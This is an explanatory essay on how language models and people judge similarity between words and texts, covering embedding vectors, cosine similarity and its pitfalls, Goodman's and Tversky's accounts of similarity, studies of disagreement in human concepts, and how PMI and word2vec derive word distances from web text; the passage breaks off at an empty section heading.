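# Human-specified and learned similarity in language models: which words and texts count as close, and who decides

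## What it means for two words to be close in a language model

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and some vectors are closer together than others. A search tool that uses such vectors returns the documents nearest to the query. When training changes how a model treats one word, words with nearby vectors tend to change with it. People set some of these distances on purpose, by scoring pairs of words for likeness or by ranking a model's answers. Most arise in training without anyone deciding how close the two words should be.

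### Tokens and their vectors

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, before a language model processes it. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) puts at 30,000 to 130,000 entries for typical models. A common word often has several entries. "Run", "run" and "run" with a space in front are different tokens, and nothing in the vocabulary marks them as the same word. A rare word may have no entry of its own and be split into two or three tokens.

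Each token has a vector at three places in the model, and one can measure closeness at any of them. The first is the input embedding, a table with one row per token. A row usually has 768 to 8,192 numbers, which start out random and change during training. The row does not depend on the sentence, so "bank" enters the model with the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans.

The model's layers then update the vector at each position using information from the surrounding text. The updated vector is an internal state. "Bank" has different internal states in "river bank" and "savings bank". Older static methods gave each word one vector for all its uses, as Durstewitz and Buehler note in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026). Developers can also make a vector for a whole sentence by averaging the states of its tokens or taking the state of the last one.

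At the output, each token has another vector, the unembedding, which the model multiplies with its final internal state to get that token's score as the next output. GPT-2 and Gemma use a single table for input and output vectors, while Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models learn two, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). Two separate tables come out quite different. In a version of the open model OLMo-1B with separate tables, Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input vector with its own output vector, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. The average was 0.01, and it rose to only 0.57 after they fitted a linear map from one table to the other. How close "car" and "bus" are in a model therefore depends on where in the model they are compared.

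The kind of closeness one finds also depends on where in the model one looks. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) looked up the nearest neighbours of "run" in the input tables of six open models, the largest about five thousand times the size of the smallest. The neighbours were mostly "run" again, written with a capital letter or preceded by a space or full stop. "Running", "runner" and "ran" were not among them. Across the two word families where the tokenizer did not distort the count, about two thirds of the top five neighbours were spelling variants like these. The variants mean the same thing, so they are close in a real sense, but people who ask whether a model puts two concepts together usually have a different kind of closeness in mind.

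### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure is the dot product: multiply two vectors position by position and add up the results. Take three made-up vectors, car = (2, 2, 1), bus = (2, 1, 2) and road = (−1, 2, 2). Then

car · bus = (2 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 8

car · road = (2 × −1) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 2) = 4

The dot product grows with the length of the vectors. Double road to (−2, 4, 4) and its dot product with car becomes 8, level with bus, although road still points the same way as before. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

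cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of its dot product with itself. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. All three original vectors have length 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89, for car and bus, and 4/9, or 0.44, for car and road. Doubling the vector for road doesn't change its cosine with car.

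### From closeness to output

Closeness between unembeddings bears directly on what a model writes. Let h be the final internal state and u(t) the unembedding of token t. The token's score is h · u(t), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(h · u(t)) / Σ exp(h · u(s))

The sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Divide the formula for "car" by the formula for "bus" and the sum drops out:

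P(car) / P(bus) = exp(h · (u(car) − u(bus)))

If two tokens have nearly equal unembeddings, the ratio of their probabilities stays near 1 unless the final hidden state h is very long. Any change in h then multiplies both probabilities by almost the same factor.

Suppose the three toy vectors are unembeddings in a vocabulary of 100 tokens, and the other 97 unembeddings are at right angles to car's. When h is zero, every score is zero and every token has a probability of 1%. Adding a quarter of car's unembedding to h, which is roughly what a training step in favour of "car" would do, raises each score by a quarter of that token's dot product with car: 2.25 for car, 2 for bus, 1 for road and 0 for the rest. The probability of "car" rises to 8.1%, and each of the 97 other tokens falls to 0.86%. "Bus" and "road" also rise, to 6.3% and 2.3%, even though the step was meant to favour only "car".

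This is only a tendency. Probabilities have to sum to 1, so once "car" and "bus" hold most of the total, raising the probability of "car" further takes some away from "bus". A model can also separate the scores of close tokens by moving h along the difference between their unembeddings, but a step of a given size opens a smaller gap than it would for distant tokens. In the toy vocabulary, that difference has length 1.41 for "car" and "bus" and 3.16 for "car" and "road", so the same size of step, taken in the best direction for each pair, opens more than twice as large a gap between "car" and "road".

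### Similarity, relatedness and contrast

The words "car" and "bus" are similar because both name vehicles, and much of what is true of a car is true of a bus. "Car" and "road" are related rather than similar, because the words belong together even though a car and a road are not alike. "Hot" and "cold" are alike in nearly every respect, since both are words for temperature and fit the same sentences, but they have opposite meanings. A difference in meaning that a model is meant to preserve, like this one, is called a contrast.

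| Pair | Same kind of thing? | Same topic? | Can one replace the other? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| car / bus | yes | yes | sometimes |
| car / road | no | yes | no |
| hot / cold | yes | yes | no, the meaning reverses |

A single distance ranks all word pairs from nearest to farthest, so it cannot satisfy two criteria that rank the same pair differently. If words are close when they are the same kind of thing, hot/cold should rank beside car/bus and ahead of car/road. If they are close when swapping them preserves the meaning, hot/cold should rank at the bottom. If they are close when they share a topic, all three pairs should rank near the top.

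Two words can have similar vectors that still record how their meanings differ. Suppose the vector for "hot" is (3, 1) and the vector for "cold" is (3, −1), where the first number marks a temperature word and the second marks which end of the scale it names. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, not far below that of "car" and "bus", but the second number distinguishes them. A later layer of the model can use that number, though nobody can recover it from the cosine alone.

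### Why a raw cosine can mislead

In many models the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a condition called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen models that turn text into vectors. In GPT-2, pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. One of the model's 768 coordinates carried 41% of the variance and dominated every dot product.

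Parupudi then measured how closely cosine's ranking of sentence pairs matched the ranking given by the labels in seven datasets, where 1 is a perfect match. The nine crowded models averaged 0.32, and removing their ten most dominant directions raised this to 0.42. Removing ten random directions barely helped, so crowding does seem to be the cause of the low scores. The ten models with well-spread vectors averaged 0.60, and no other simple measure beat cosine by a useful margin on them. Nearly all of those ten had training designed for comparing texts.

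A cosine of, say, 0.6 has no fixed meaning. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports that the average cosine between vocabulary tokens in text-embedding models ranges from 0.26 in gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct to 0.81 in instructor-large. A pair at 0.6 is therefore closer than average in gte-Qwen2 and farther apart than average in instructor-large. Shravan found that averages also vary between input embedding tables, from 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3-Base to 0.45 in the small SmolLM2-135M.

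It is less clear whether the cone is a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reviews the suspected causes, including the use of one table for input and output and the effect of rare tokens on training. It also argues that syntax may itself favour such a shape, and that squeezing the vectors into fewer dimensions may help a model generalise. Either way, the cone makes distances harder to interpret, though subtracting the average vector first, as Shravan does before looking up neighbours, removes part of it.

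A harder problem is that a model's behaviour does not determine its cosines. If we double the first number in every unembedding in the toy vocabulary and halve the first number in every internal state, every product stays the same, and so does every probability. But the cosine of car and bus rises from 0.89 to 0.95, and that of car and road falls from 0.44 to −0.13. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that any invertible linear change to the unembeddings, with the matching inverse change to the internal states, leaves the softmax output unchanged.

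Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on small trained image classifiers, not language models. The predictions stayed the same, but the lists of ten nearest neighbours changed. On average, 72% of the items on either list, before or after the change, were on both. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with nearly the same predictions, in which unembeddings that are nearest neighbours in one model lie apart in the other.

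Which of these equivalent arrangements a real model ends up with depends on its training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for simple linear models of the kind used to recommend products. The choice of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's numbers small, could by itself change the cosines, sometimes making them meaningless, and they expected the problem to be at least as bad in deep networks. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is measuring angles that the training never controlled. If every vector is held to length 1 throughout training, the stretching is impossible and cosine is sound. Many sentence-embedding models are trained this way. The softmax formula above has no such constraint, so the warning from Steck and colleagues still applies to the unembeddings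 of an ordinary language model.

Cosines still carry some information, since arbitrary numbers would not agree with the labels at 0.60. But a cosine is evidence about one model with one training history, and a claim that a model treats two things as close is safer if it also rests on the model's outputs. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting two internal states as close if they lead to similar output probabilities, a measure that stretching the coordinates cannot change.

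### Where the distances come from

Human-specified similarity is closeness that people deliberately put into a system, for example by scoring a pair of words, marking two sentences as paraphrases, or listing terms to treat alike. Learned similarity is closeness that comes out of training without anyone specifying it for that pair. One model normally contains both, and the first can produce the second. If annotators label "car" and "automobile" as equivalent, training on that label may also change how close "truck" is to other words. That change is learned, because the annotators never mentioned "truck".

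These distances come from three main sources. Most come from web text, where a model learns to predict the next token and tends to give similar vectors to words that co-occur with similar sets of words. Annotated pairs come from people who rate or label texts under written guidelines, and developers of search and sentence-embedding models use them to move the vectors of chosen texts closer together. Durstewitz and Buehler use such models to compare what different people mean by a concept because the training has calibrated the distances to human judgements. Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, and developers train chat models on it with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO). These labels don't measure similarity, but the training adjusts the same vectors and so can change distances that no annotator considered.

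## Why similarity depends on what is compared, and how much people differ

Someone who scores word pairs for similarity must first decide what kind of likeness counts. "Car" and "bus" name similar things, while "car" and "care" have similar spellings. The feature in which two things are alike is the respect of comparison. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that a claim of similarity has no definite content until someone specifies that respect.

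In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport check-in, a bystander may notice shape, colour and material, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about the owner and destination. Two suitcases that are very similar to the pilot may share nothing that matters to the passenger, and neither person is mistaken.

Like a claim of similarity, "it moves" is incomplete until one names a frame of reference. But Goodman pointed out that naming the frame completes the statement about motion, whereas naming the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" superfluous. If a car and a bus are similar in that both carry passengers, we can just say that both carry passengers. The same applies to printed letters. A lower-case "a" looks more like a "d" than like a capital "A", so overall likeness can't be what makes two marks the same letter. To say that all a's are alike in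 being a's adds nothing to saying that they are a's.

Goodman also applied the point to prediction. Whatever happens, the future is certain to resemble the past in some way. One can draw a straight line or any number of curves through a few measured points on a graph, and wherever the next point falls, it will lie on one of them. A new text likewise resembles a language model's training examples in countless respects, and the model's output depends on which of these respects training has made it sensitive to.

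### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every feature is counted, every pair of things shares the same number of features. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it would make an ugly duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Counting all shared features therefore doesn't avoid the need to choose the respect in which things are compared.

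The proof treats each feature as the class of things that have it, and counts the classes that can be formed from n distinct objects. Each object can be either in or out of a class, so there are 2^n classes, including the empty one. A class that contains two particular objects can still include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such classes, whichever two objects we pick.

For the three words "car", "bus" and "road" there are 2^3 = 8 classes, and it is easy to find a feature that picks out each one:

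| Feature of the word | car | bus | road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| has ten letters | no | no | no |
| contains a c | yes | no | no |
| contains a u | no | yes | no |
| has four letters | no | no | yes |
| names a vehicle | yes | yes | no |
| contains an r | yes | no | yes |
| contains no c | no | yes | yes |
| is an English noun | yes | yes | yes |

"Car" and "bus" share two features, since both name a vehicle and both are nouns. "Car" and "road" also share two, since both contain an r and both are nouns. "Bus" and "road" share two as well, matching 2^(3−2) = 2. Dividing by the number of features that at least one of the pair has still gives all three pairs the same score, 2/6 or one third. The score is one third however many objects there are.

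Leaving "contains no c" off the list gives it a weight of zero, which is already a choice about what matters. Suppose we add up the weights of the shared features instead of counting them. If every feature has a weight of 1, each pair scores 2. If we raise the weight of "names a vehicle" to 5, car/bus scores 6 and the other pairs stay at 2. If we raise "contains an r" to 5 instead, car/road scores highest. We can produce any ranking of the pairs by choosing weights for the features that exactly two words share. A ranking by shared features therefore depends on a weighting, even if no one wrote the weights down. The input embedding tables in which the nearest neighbours of "run" were mostly other spellings of "run" give spelling a heavy weight that no one chose.

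### Where the weights could come from

Nobody disputes the counting, but its implications for similarity are open to dispute. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, considers three ways to avoid the conclusion that everything is equally similar. The argument works just as well with the eight features in the three-word example. This rules out the explanation many philosophers had given, that the problem arises because any two things share infinitely many properties.

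Another response is to deny that every class corresponds to a real property. David Armstrong's theory, for instance, accepts combined properties, such as being red and square, but not negative ones, such as not being red, or either-or ones. Blumson argues, following John Bacon, that this theory implies that each thing has at most one property. Any two different things would then resemble each other to degree zero, so the degree of resemblance would again be the same for every pair.

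Blumson would still count properties, but weight them by how natural or important they are. Goodman had already considered importance and thought it too unstable to help, because it changes with context and people's interests. Naturalness would be more stable if some features matter more than others regardless of anyone's interests. Colours make this plausible, since blue seems closer to purple than to yellow whoever compares them. It is harder to see why naming a vehicle would be a more natural feature of a word than relating to traffic, and a car dealer and a town planner could reasonably weight the two differently. If capable learners converge on the same categories, as some researchers claim, the weights might come from learning. Even then, someone rating word pairs would need to know which features to consider, and they couldn't work that out from naturalness alone.

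### Tversky's contrast model

Psychologists can find out which features people count. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among twelve vehicles, including car, bus, sled and elevator. Another 40 people had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its characteristic features. The similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the number of listed features two vehicles shared, and −0.36 with the number that only one of them had. Counting works here because the people who wrote the lists had already selected the features, and in 70 seconds hardly anyone would include one as trivial as the word "bus" having no c.

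Tversky's contrast model turns this into a formula for how similar object a is to object b:

S(a, b) = θ · f(shared) − α · f(only a) − β · f(only b)

Here "shared" is the set of features that both objects have, "only a" is the set that a has and b lacks, and "only b" is the set that b has and a lacks. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. The function and the weights can all change with the task, so the formula describes a family of similarity scales.

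Similarity need not be the same in both directions in this model. In the sentence "a is like b", a is the subject and b is the referent. Tversky supposed that people attend more to the subject, which makes α larger than β. Suppose the features that North Korea and China share have a prominence of 5, North Korea's own features 2, and China's own 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25,

S(North Korea, China) = 5 − (0.5 × 2) − (0.25 × 6) = 2.5

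S(China, North Korea) = 5 − (0.5 × 6) − (0.25 × 2) = 1.5

North Korea is then more like China than China is like North Korea. Cosine similarity can't represent this difference because it is always the same in either order.

Tversky tested the prediction on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries, one more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse, and for every pair, most students preferred the wording that put the less prominent country first. Two other groups of 77 rated the pairs on a 20-point scale, each group in one direction, and the average was reliably higher when the less prominent country was compared to the more prominent one. The effect also appeared in a task without ratings, in which 32 people saw letters flashed briefly on a noisy screen and pressed a key to report whether each one matched a known standard.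 They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when all the strokes of the flashed letter were part of the standard, as with a flashed F and a standard E, and 12.4% of the time when the roles were reversed.

The asymmetry in Tversky's ratings has been hard to reproduce. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) asked 84 American students to rate pairs of animals and countries, some of them from Tversky's list, on a nine-point scale. When the list held only animals and countries, the countries averaged 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other, and the animals averaged 4.88 in both. A second attempt, with 261 students and 30 mixed pairs such as zebra and skunk, also failed to find the effect. It appeared only when the same people rated each pair in one direction and then immediately in the other, and it was small, at 4.22 against 3.97. So direction matters somewhat, mostly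 when the task draws attention to it. Tversky thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many settings, and on this evidence a symmetric measure such as cosine loses little for rating word pairs.

Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from a to c can't exceed the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Tversky offered a counterexample that goes back to William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two are close on the map, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Representing the countries as vectors limits how dissimilar Jamaica and Russia can be. If the vectors for Jamaica and Cuba have a cosine of 0.9, the angle between them is about 26 degrees. If those for Cuba and Russia also have a cosine of 0.9, then Jamaica and Russia are at most about 52 degrees apart,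 and their cosine is at least 0.62.

Tversky noted that such examples do not necessarily refute the triangle inequality, because ratings have no natural zero and adding a large enough constant to every distance between different things will always restore it. Later experiments by Tversky and Itamar Gati, however, did find violations when objects were similar in entirely different respects. The Jamaica example also changes respects, since geography links one pair and politics the other. If we compare only politics, Jamaica is no longer close to Cuba, and the example no longer conflicts with the inequality.

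### Can similarity be defended?

Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Decock and Douven, in *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, think this goes too far. They accept that similarity depends on context, but they argue that a theory can include the context and still be precise. Tversky's model includes it through the choice of features and their prominence. The model can also describe how the other items on a list affect a judgement. If every country on a list is European, being European makes no difference to the similarity ratings. Adding a country from elsewhere makes that feature stand out, which can change how similar people find two of the original countries.

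Decock and Douven also defend a geometric account by Peter Gärdenfors. It uses many spaces instead of one for all comparisons, such as a space for colour, another for shape and another for time. The context determines which spaces are used and how far each is stretched. Stretching an axis changes which items are close, as it did with the toy word vectors. The account can also allow for asymmetry, because comparing China with North Korea may involve different spaces from comparing North Korea with China.

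If any surprising judgement can be put down to a change of space, the theory rules out very little, unless something else predicts which space people will use. Douglas Medin and colleagues found evidence that people may settle on the respect that matters while making the comparison, so an experimenter can't always fix it beforehand. Feature lists have a similar weakness. *On the similarity of features* objects to Tversky's model on the grounds that people identify features by judging similarity in the first place. To list "has wheels" for both a car and a bus, for example, one must already treat a car's wheels and a bus's wheels as the same kind of thing.

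I would not read the defence as a refutation of Goodman, since both sides agree that likeness is always likeness in some respect.

They disagree about whether a notion this dependent on context can still be useful. In language models, context can affect similarity through the internal states, which change with the surrounding text. A fixed table of cosines between words can't take context into account, and neither could the old geometric theories that Tversky attacked.

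### How far people disagree

If the instructions don't say in what respect to compare things, people may choose different ones. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's similarity judgments differ, using 1,799 people in the United States recruited through an online work platform. Half judged ten animals, from finch and robin to seal and whale, and half judged ten US politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Donald Trump. In this triplet task, each person got one target, such as "finch", and chose which of two others was more similar to it. They saw each of the 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals or politicians twice. For each choice, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Researchers have since given the same comparisons to language models.

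People gave the same answer on both occasions 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. To estimate how many versions of each concept there were, Marti and colleagues sorted people into groups with similar answers. Their method starts from a rule that gives each possible grouping a probability before it considers any answers. In the setting they used, the probability of splitting n people into k groups of sizes x₁ to x_k is

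P = (x₁ − 1)! × … × (x_k − 1)! / n!

For three people, this gives a probability of one third to a single group, one sixth to each of the three ways of splitting off one person, and one sixth to three separate groups. The rule favours a few large groups over many small ones. The method then combines these probabilities with how well each grouping explains the answers. It assumes that two members of a group agree on a question 88% of the time, which is how often one person gives the same answer when asked twice. A "variant" of a concept is therefore a group whose members differ from one another about as much as one person differs from themselves.

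| | Animals | Politicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variants per concept, similarity task | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
| Variants per concept, feature task | 6 to 11 | 6 to 16 |
| Chance that two people share a variant | 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

These are only the variants found among roughly 90 people per concept in the similarity task. To estimate how many the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues used a method that ecologists use to count species. Its basic form adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number observed, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. For example, if four of 12 groups have one member and two have two members, it adds about 4, for a total of 16. Many one-person groups suggest that a larger sample would contain more variants. A refined version of this formula gave estimates as high as 50 for the whole population. The abstract reports at least ten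 to thirty variants, though the counts for some animals were slightly below ten.

People were mostly unaware of the disagreement. They expected about two thirds of others to give the same answer as they did, whether the actual share was near 0% or as high as about 80%, so even people whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority. Their guesses rose only for answers that at least 80% of people gave.

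In a second experiment, the feature task, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Trump is rich and not humble, but split over whether he is interesting. Marti and colleagues report that the number of variants per concept matched the first experiment well, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the two lists of counts. This is weaker support than it sounds, because all the counts are positive and of similar size, so two unrelated lists in these ranges would also have a cosine of around 0.9. The better evidence is that the second experiment used a different kind of question and again found several variants of every concept.

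The exact number of variants is less certain than the finding that there are several. It depends on the 88% consistency figure, which may be too high because people who see a question twice in one sitting may remember their first answer. If it is too high, some of the groups are noise. But 36 comparisons among ten familiar items can't reveal every difference, so Marti and colleagues think their counts are too low. They also report that two random people agreed on a comparison 50% of the time, with averages for single concepts as low as 33%. Simple agreement can't be that low, because if a share p of people choose one of two options, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The reported figure must measure something else, but the grouping doesn't depend on it.

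It is also unclear whether the groups hold different concepts. If two people are asked whether a chicken or a whale is more similar to a penguin, one may think of birds and the other of animals that swim in cold seas. They may know the same facts about penguins but weight them differently. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on the respect in which things are compared, but argue that different answers still point to some underlying difference. The feature task partly avoids this problem because each question names a feature, though people may also differ in what they mean by a word like "graceful". Anyone collecting similarity scores can name the respect in the instructions, which should help if people weight the same facts differently but will help less if they understand the words differently.

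### Definitions in people's own words

Durstewitz and Buehler studied the same question by asking 125 people from 18 countries to define nine concepts: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. Participants completed sentences such as "A plant is…" in 100 to 150 characters. A sentence-embedding model turned each definition into a vector. The distance between two people's definitions was (1 − cosine)/2, and the sharedness of a concept was 1 minus the average distance.

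Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". In cosines, that is an average of 0.57 between two people's definitions of a plant and 0.69 for a jacket. By this measure, two people's definitions of a plant were slightly less similar than one person's definition of a rose and another's definition of a flower, which had an average cosine of 0.60. The comparison is rough, because an embedding model may draw finer distinctions in some subjects than in others. In each set of three concepts, the broadest was the least shared. Concepts of natural things were no more widely shared than those of clothes or games, although one might expect everyone to have the same experience of plants and flowers.

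Durstewitz and Buehler also split each distance into an average for the concept, a contribution from each of the two people, and a remainder. The personal contributions accounted for 65% to 73% of the variation, meaning that some people's definitions were far from nearly everyone else's. They take this as support for stable personal concepts, but each person defined each concept only once, so an unusual definition could reflect either an unusual concept or the words that person happened to choose that day.

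A second test better shows how much is personal. Participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their understanding of a concept, for example a tall oak in a forest or a small orchid in a pot for "plant". Picking the description closer to a participant's own definition predicted the choice 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using another participant's definition predicted it 60.6% of the time. Most of the definitions' predictive value was therefore shared across participants, and the personal part added 2.4 percentage points.

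The participants were mostly young, and four in five were not native speakers of English. The embedding model used to measure similarity was also trained on web text and human similarity judgements, which shape what it counts as similar. Two other embedding models gave broadly the same results, but they were trained in similar ways. In a follow-up, Durstewitz extends the method to free associations, the words people give in response to a cue, and suggests using it to study whether judges understand "justice" and "punishment" as the people they govern do.

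### What "the human judgement" can mean

Almost everyone agrees that a seal has no feathers, so a model that disagrees is wrong by any human standard. People give different answers to "Is a seal graceful?", and a single figure hides that spread. If half of a group rate a pair 1 out of 9 for similarity and the other half rate it 9, the average is 5, a score that nobody gave.

Majority votes can also contradict each other, even when every group is consistent. Suppose three equal groups rank three animals by their similarity to a penguin. One group puts chicken first, then whale, then seal. Another puts whale first, then seal, then chicken, and the last puts seal first, then chicken, then whale. Two groups out of three place chicken above whale, two place whale above seal, and two place seal above chicken. These majority answers form a cycle, so no set of distances can reproduce them.

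A similarity score is easier to interpret when it is reported with the question people answered, the group they came from and how much they disagreed. Asking raters how sure they are that most people agree with them is a poor substitute for asking more raters. In the experiment by Marti and colleagues, people expected about two thirds of others to agree with them even when almost none did.

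## How web text sets the distances between words

In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that words people use in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea linguists now call the distributional hypothesis. "Car" and "bus" both appear near "driver" and "passenger", so a program that only counts neighbouring words can group them without any other information about vehicles. Ranking by shared features requires a weight for each feature. Here the weights come from the text, so a feature of cars matters to the extent that it changes which words people write near "car".

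### Counting neighbours

A raw count of how often two words occur together is a poor measure of association, because "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the count with what chance would produce. For a word w and a context c, which here is just another word nearby,

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))] = log [#(w, c) × D / (#(w) × #(c))]

P is a probability, # is a count, and D is the total number of word–context pairs in the text. PMI is 0 if a word and a context occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

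Suppose a text yields 10,000 word-context pairs. Four of its words occur in 100 pairs each, and five of its contexts occur in 1,000 pairs each. By chance, we would expect each of these words to occur with each of these contexts in 100 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 10 pairs. The table gives made-up counts, with the PMI in brackets. The logarithms are to base 2, so a PMI of 2 means that a word and context occur together four times as often as expected by chance.

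| | driver | ticket | weather | summer | winter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| car | 40 (2) | 10 (0) | 5 (−1) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) |
| bus | 20 (1) | 40 (2) | 5 (−1) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) |
| hot | 5 (−1) | 5 (−1) | 40 (2) | 40 (2) | 10 (0) |
| cold | 5 (−1) | 5 (−1) | 40 (2) | 10 (0) | 40 (2) |

Each row of PMI values is already a vector. The cosine between rows is 0.55 for car and bus, −0.57 for car and hot, and 0.60 for hot and cold, so the opposites are slightly closer than the two vehicles.

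The distances also depend on what counts as a word's context. If the context is the whole document, the method tends to place related words close together, such as "car" and "road", because the same documents mention both. If the context is only the one or two words on either side, the method tends to favour similar words, such as "car" and "bus", because they fit the same slot in a sentence.

### From counts to trained vectors

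Word2vec, a widely used program, makes word vectors without building such a table. Its skip-gram method gives every word a vector w and every context a vector c, all random at first. For each word and context that occur together in the text, training raises the dot product w · c. It also draws k contexts at random and lowers their dot products with the same word. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out the values at which these dot products settle.

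Write x for w · c. The method treats σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) as the probability that the pair came from the text and not from a random draw. The pair appears #(w, c) times as a real example and, on average, k × #(w) × #(c) / D times as a random one. The part of the training objective that depends on x is therefore

#(w, c) × log σ(x) + k × (#(w) × #(c) / D) × log σ(−x)

This is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when σ(x)/σ(−x) equals the number of real examples divided by the number of random ones. Since σ(x)/σ(−x) is just e^x, taking logarithms gives

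w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

For "car" and "driver" with k = 5, there are 40 real examples and 5 × 10 = 50 random ones, so e^x is 0.8 and the product settles at −0.22. The logarithms here are natural, which rescales the PMI table without changing any cosine. Skip-gram training thus factorises the PMI table, shifted down by log k. It finds two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose products reproduce the shifted table.

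The equation is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every product to take its own value, and in practice they are much too short. Levy and Goldberg trained on 1.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers. Training missed the best possible value of the objective by 6% to 39%. An error on a frequent pair affects the objective more than one on a rare pair, so the vectors fit common usage better.

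The equation also relates words to contexts, and Levy and Goldberg knew of no proof that it brings similar words close to each other. If two words have identical rows in the table, though, the difference between their vectors has a dot product of zero with every context vector, so the two word vectors must be the same if the context vectors span the whole space. If the rows are only similar, the table doesn't determine the cosine between the word vectors, just as a model's behaviour doesn't determine the cosines between its unembeddings.

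There is also more direct evidence that the similarities between words come mostly from the co-occurrence counts. Levy and Goldberg skipped the training and used the shifted PMI values themselves as vectors. They set every negative value to zero, reasoning that people readily associate "Canada" with "snow" but seldom notice that it doesn't go with "desert". These vectors did better than the trained ones on two tests of word similarity.

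### What next-word prediction adds

A large language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so its context is a whole passage, and the internal state h takes the place of the context vector. The logarithm of the softmax formula is

log P(t | passage) = h · u(t) − log Z

where u(t) is the unembedding of token t and Z is the sum over the vocabulary, which is the same for every token at that point. The model is again fitting dot products to a table of how words go with contexts. This table holds log P(t | c), while PMI is log P(t | c) − log P(t), so the two differ only by a constant for each word. Levy and Goldberg found the same kind of table, again shifted by log k, behind an older way of training word vectors called noise-contrastive estimation.

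If two tokens are equally likely after every passage, every hidden state h must give them the same score, so training moves their unembeddings closer together. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives word vectors from a matrix with one row per word, in which words that follow similar contexts have similar rows. In its small illustrative dataset, animal words gathered on one side and plant words on the other, although the only task was to predict the next word.

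A full-sized model is under the same pressure, but the result is messier. Its vectors have few dimensions compared with the number of possible passages, and many layers of computation lie between the input and the output. The pressure also acts on tokens, such as the various spellings of "run", rather than on concepts.

### Why opposites end up close

People write about the temperature of soup, hands, weather and bath water, and most of what they write would make sense with either "hot" or "cold". For example, "The soup was too" can continue with either word. In the toy table, both words have "weather" as their strongest context and "driver" and "ticket" as their weakest. They differ only in the "summer" and "winter" contexts.

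However, the vectors for "hot" and "cold" can't become identical in a next-word model. Suppose "hot" is twice as likely as "cold" after "the soup was too", while "cold" is a hundred times as likely as "hot" after "she shivered because the room was". The logarithm of the probability of "hot" divided by that of "cold" is h · (u(hot) − u(cold)), which has to be 0.69 in the first case and −4.6 in the second. The two unembeddings must therefore differ in some direction, but they can be nearly alike in every other direction, as in the earlier example with (3, 1) for "hot" and (3, −1) for "cold".

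The argument implies that opposites will be close, but not whether "hot" will be closer to "cold" or to "warm". That depends on how often a text contains passages that distinguish these words.

### Directions between opposites

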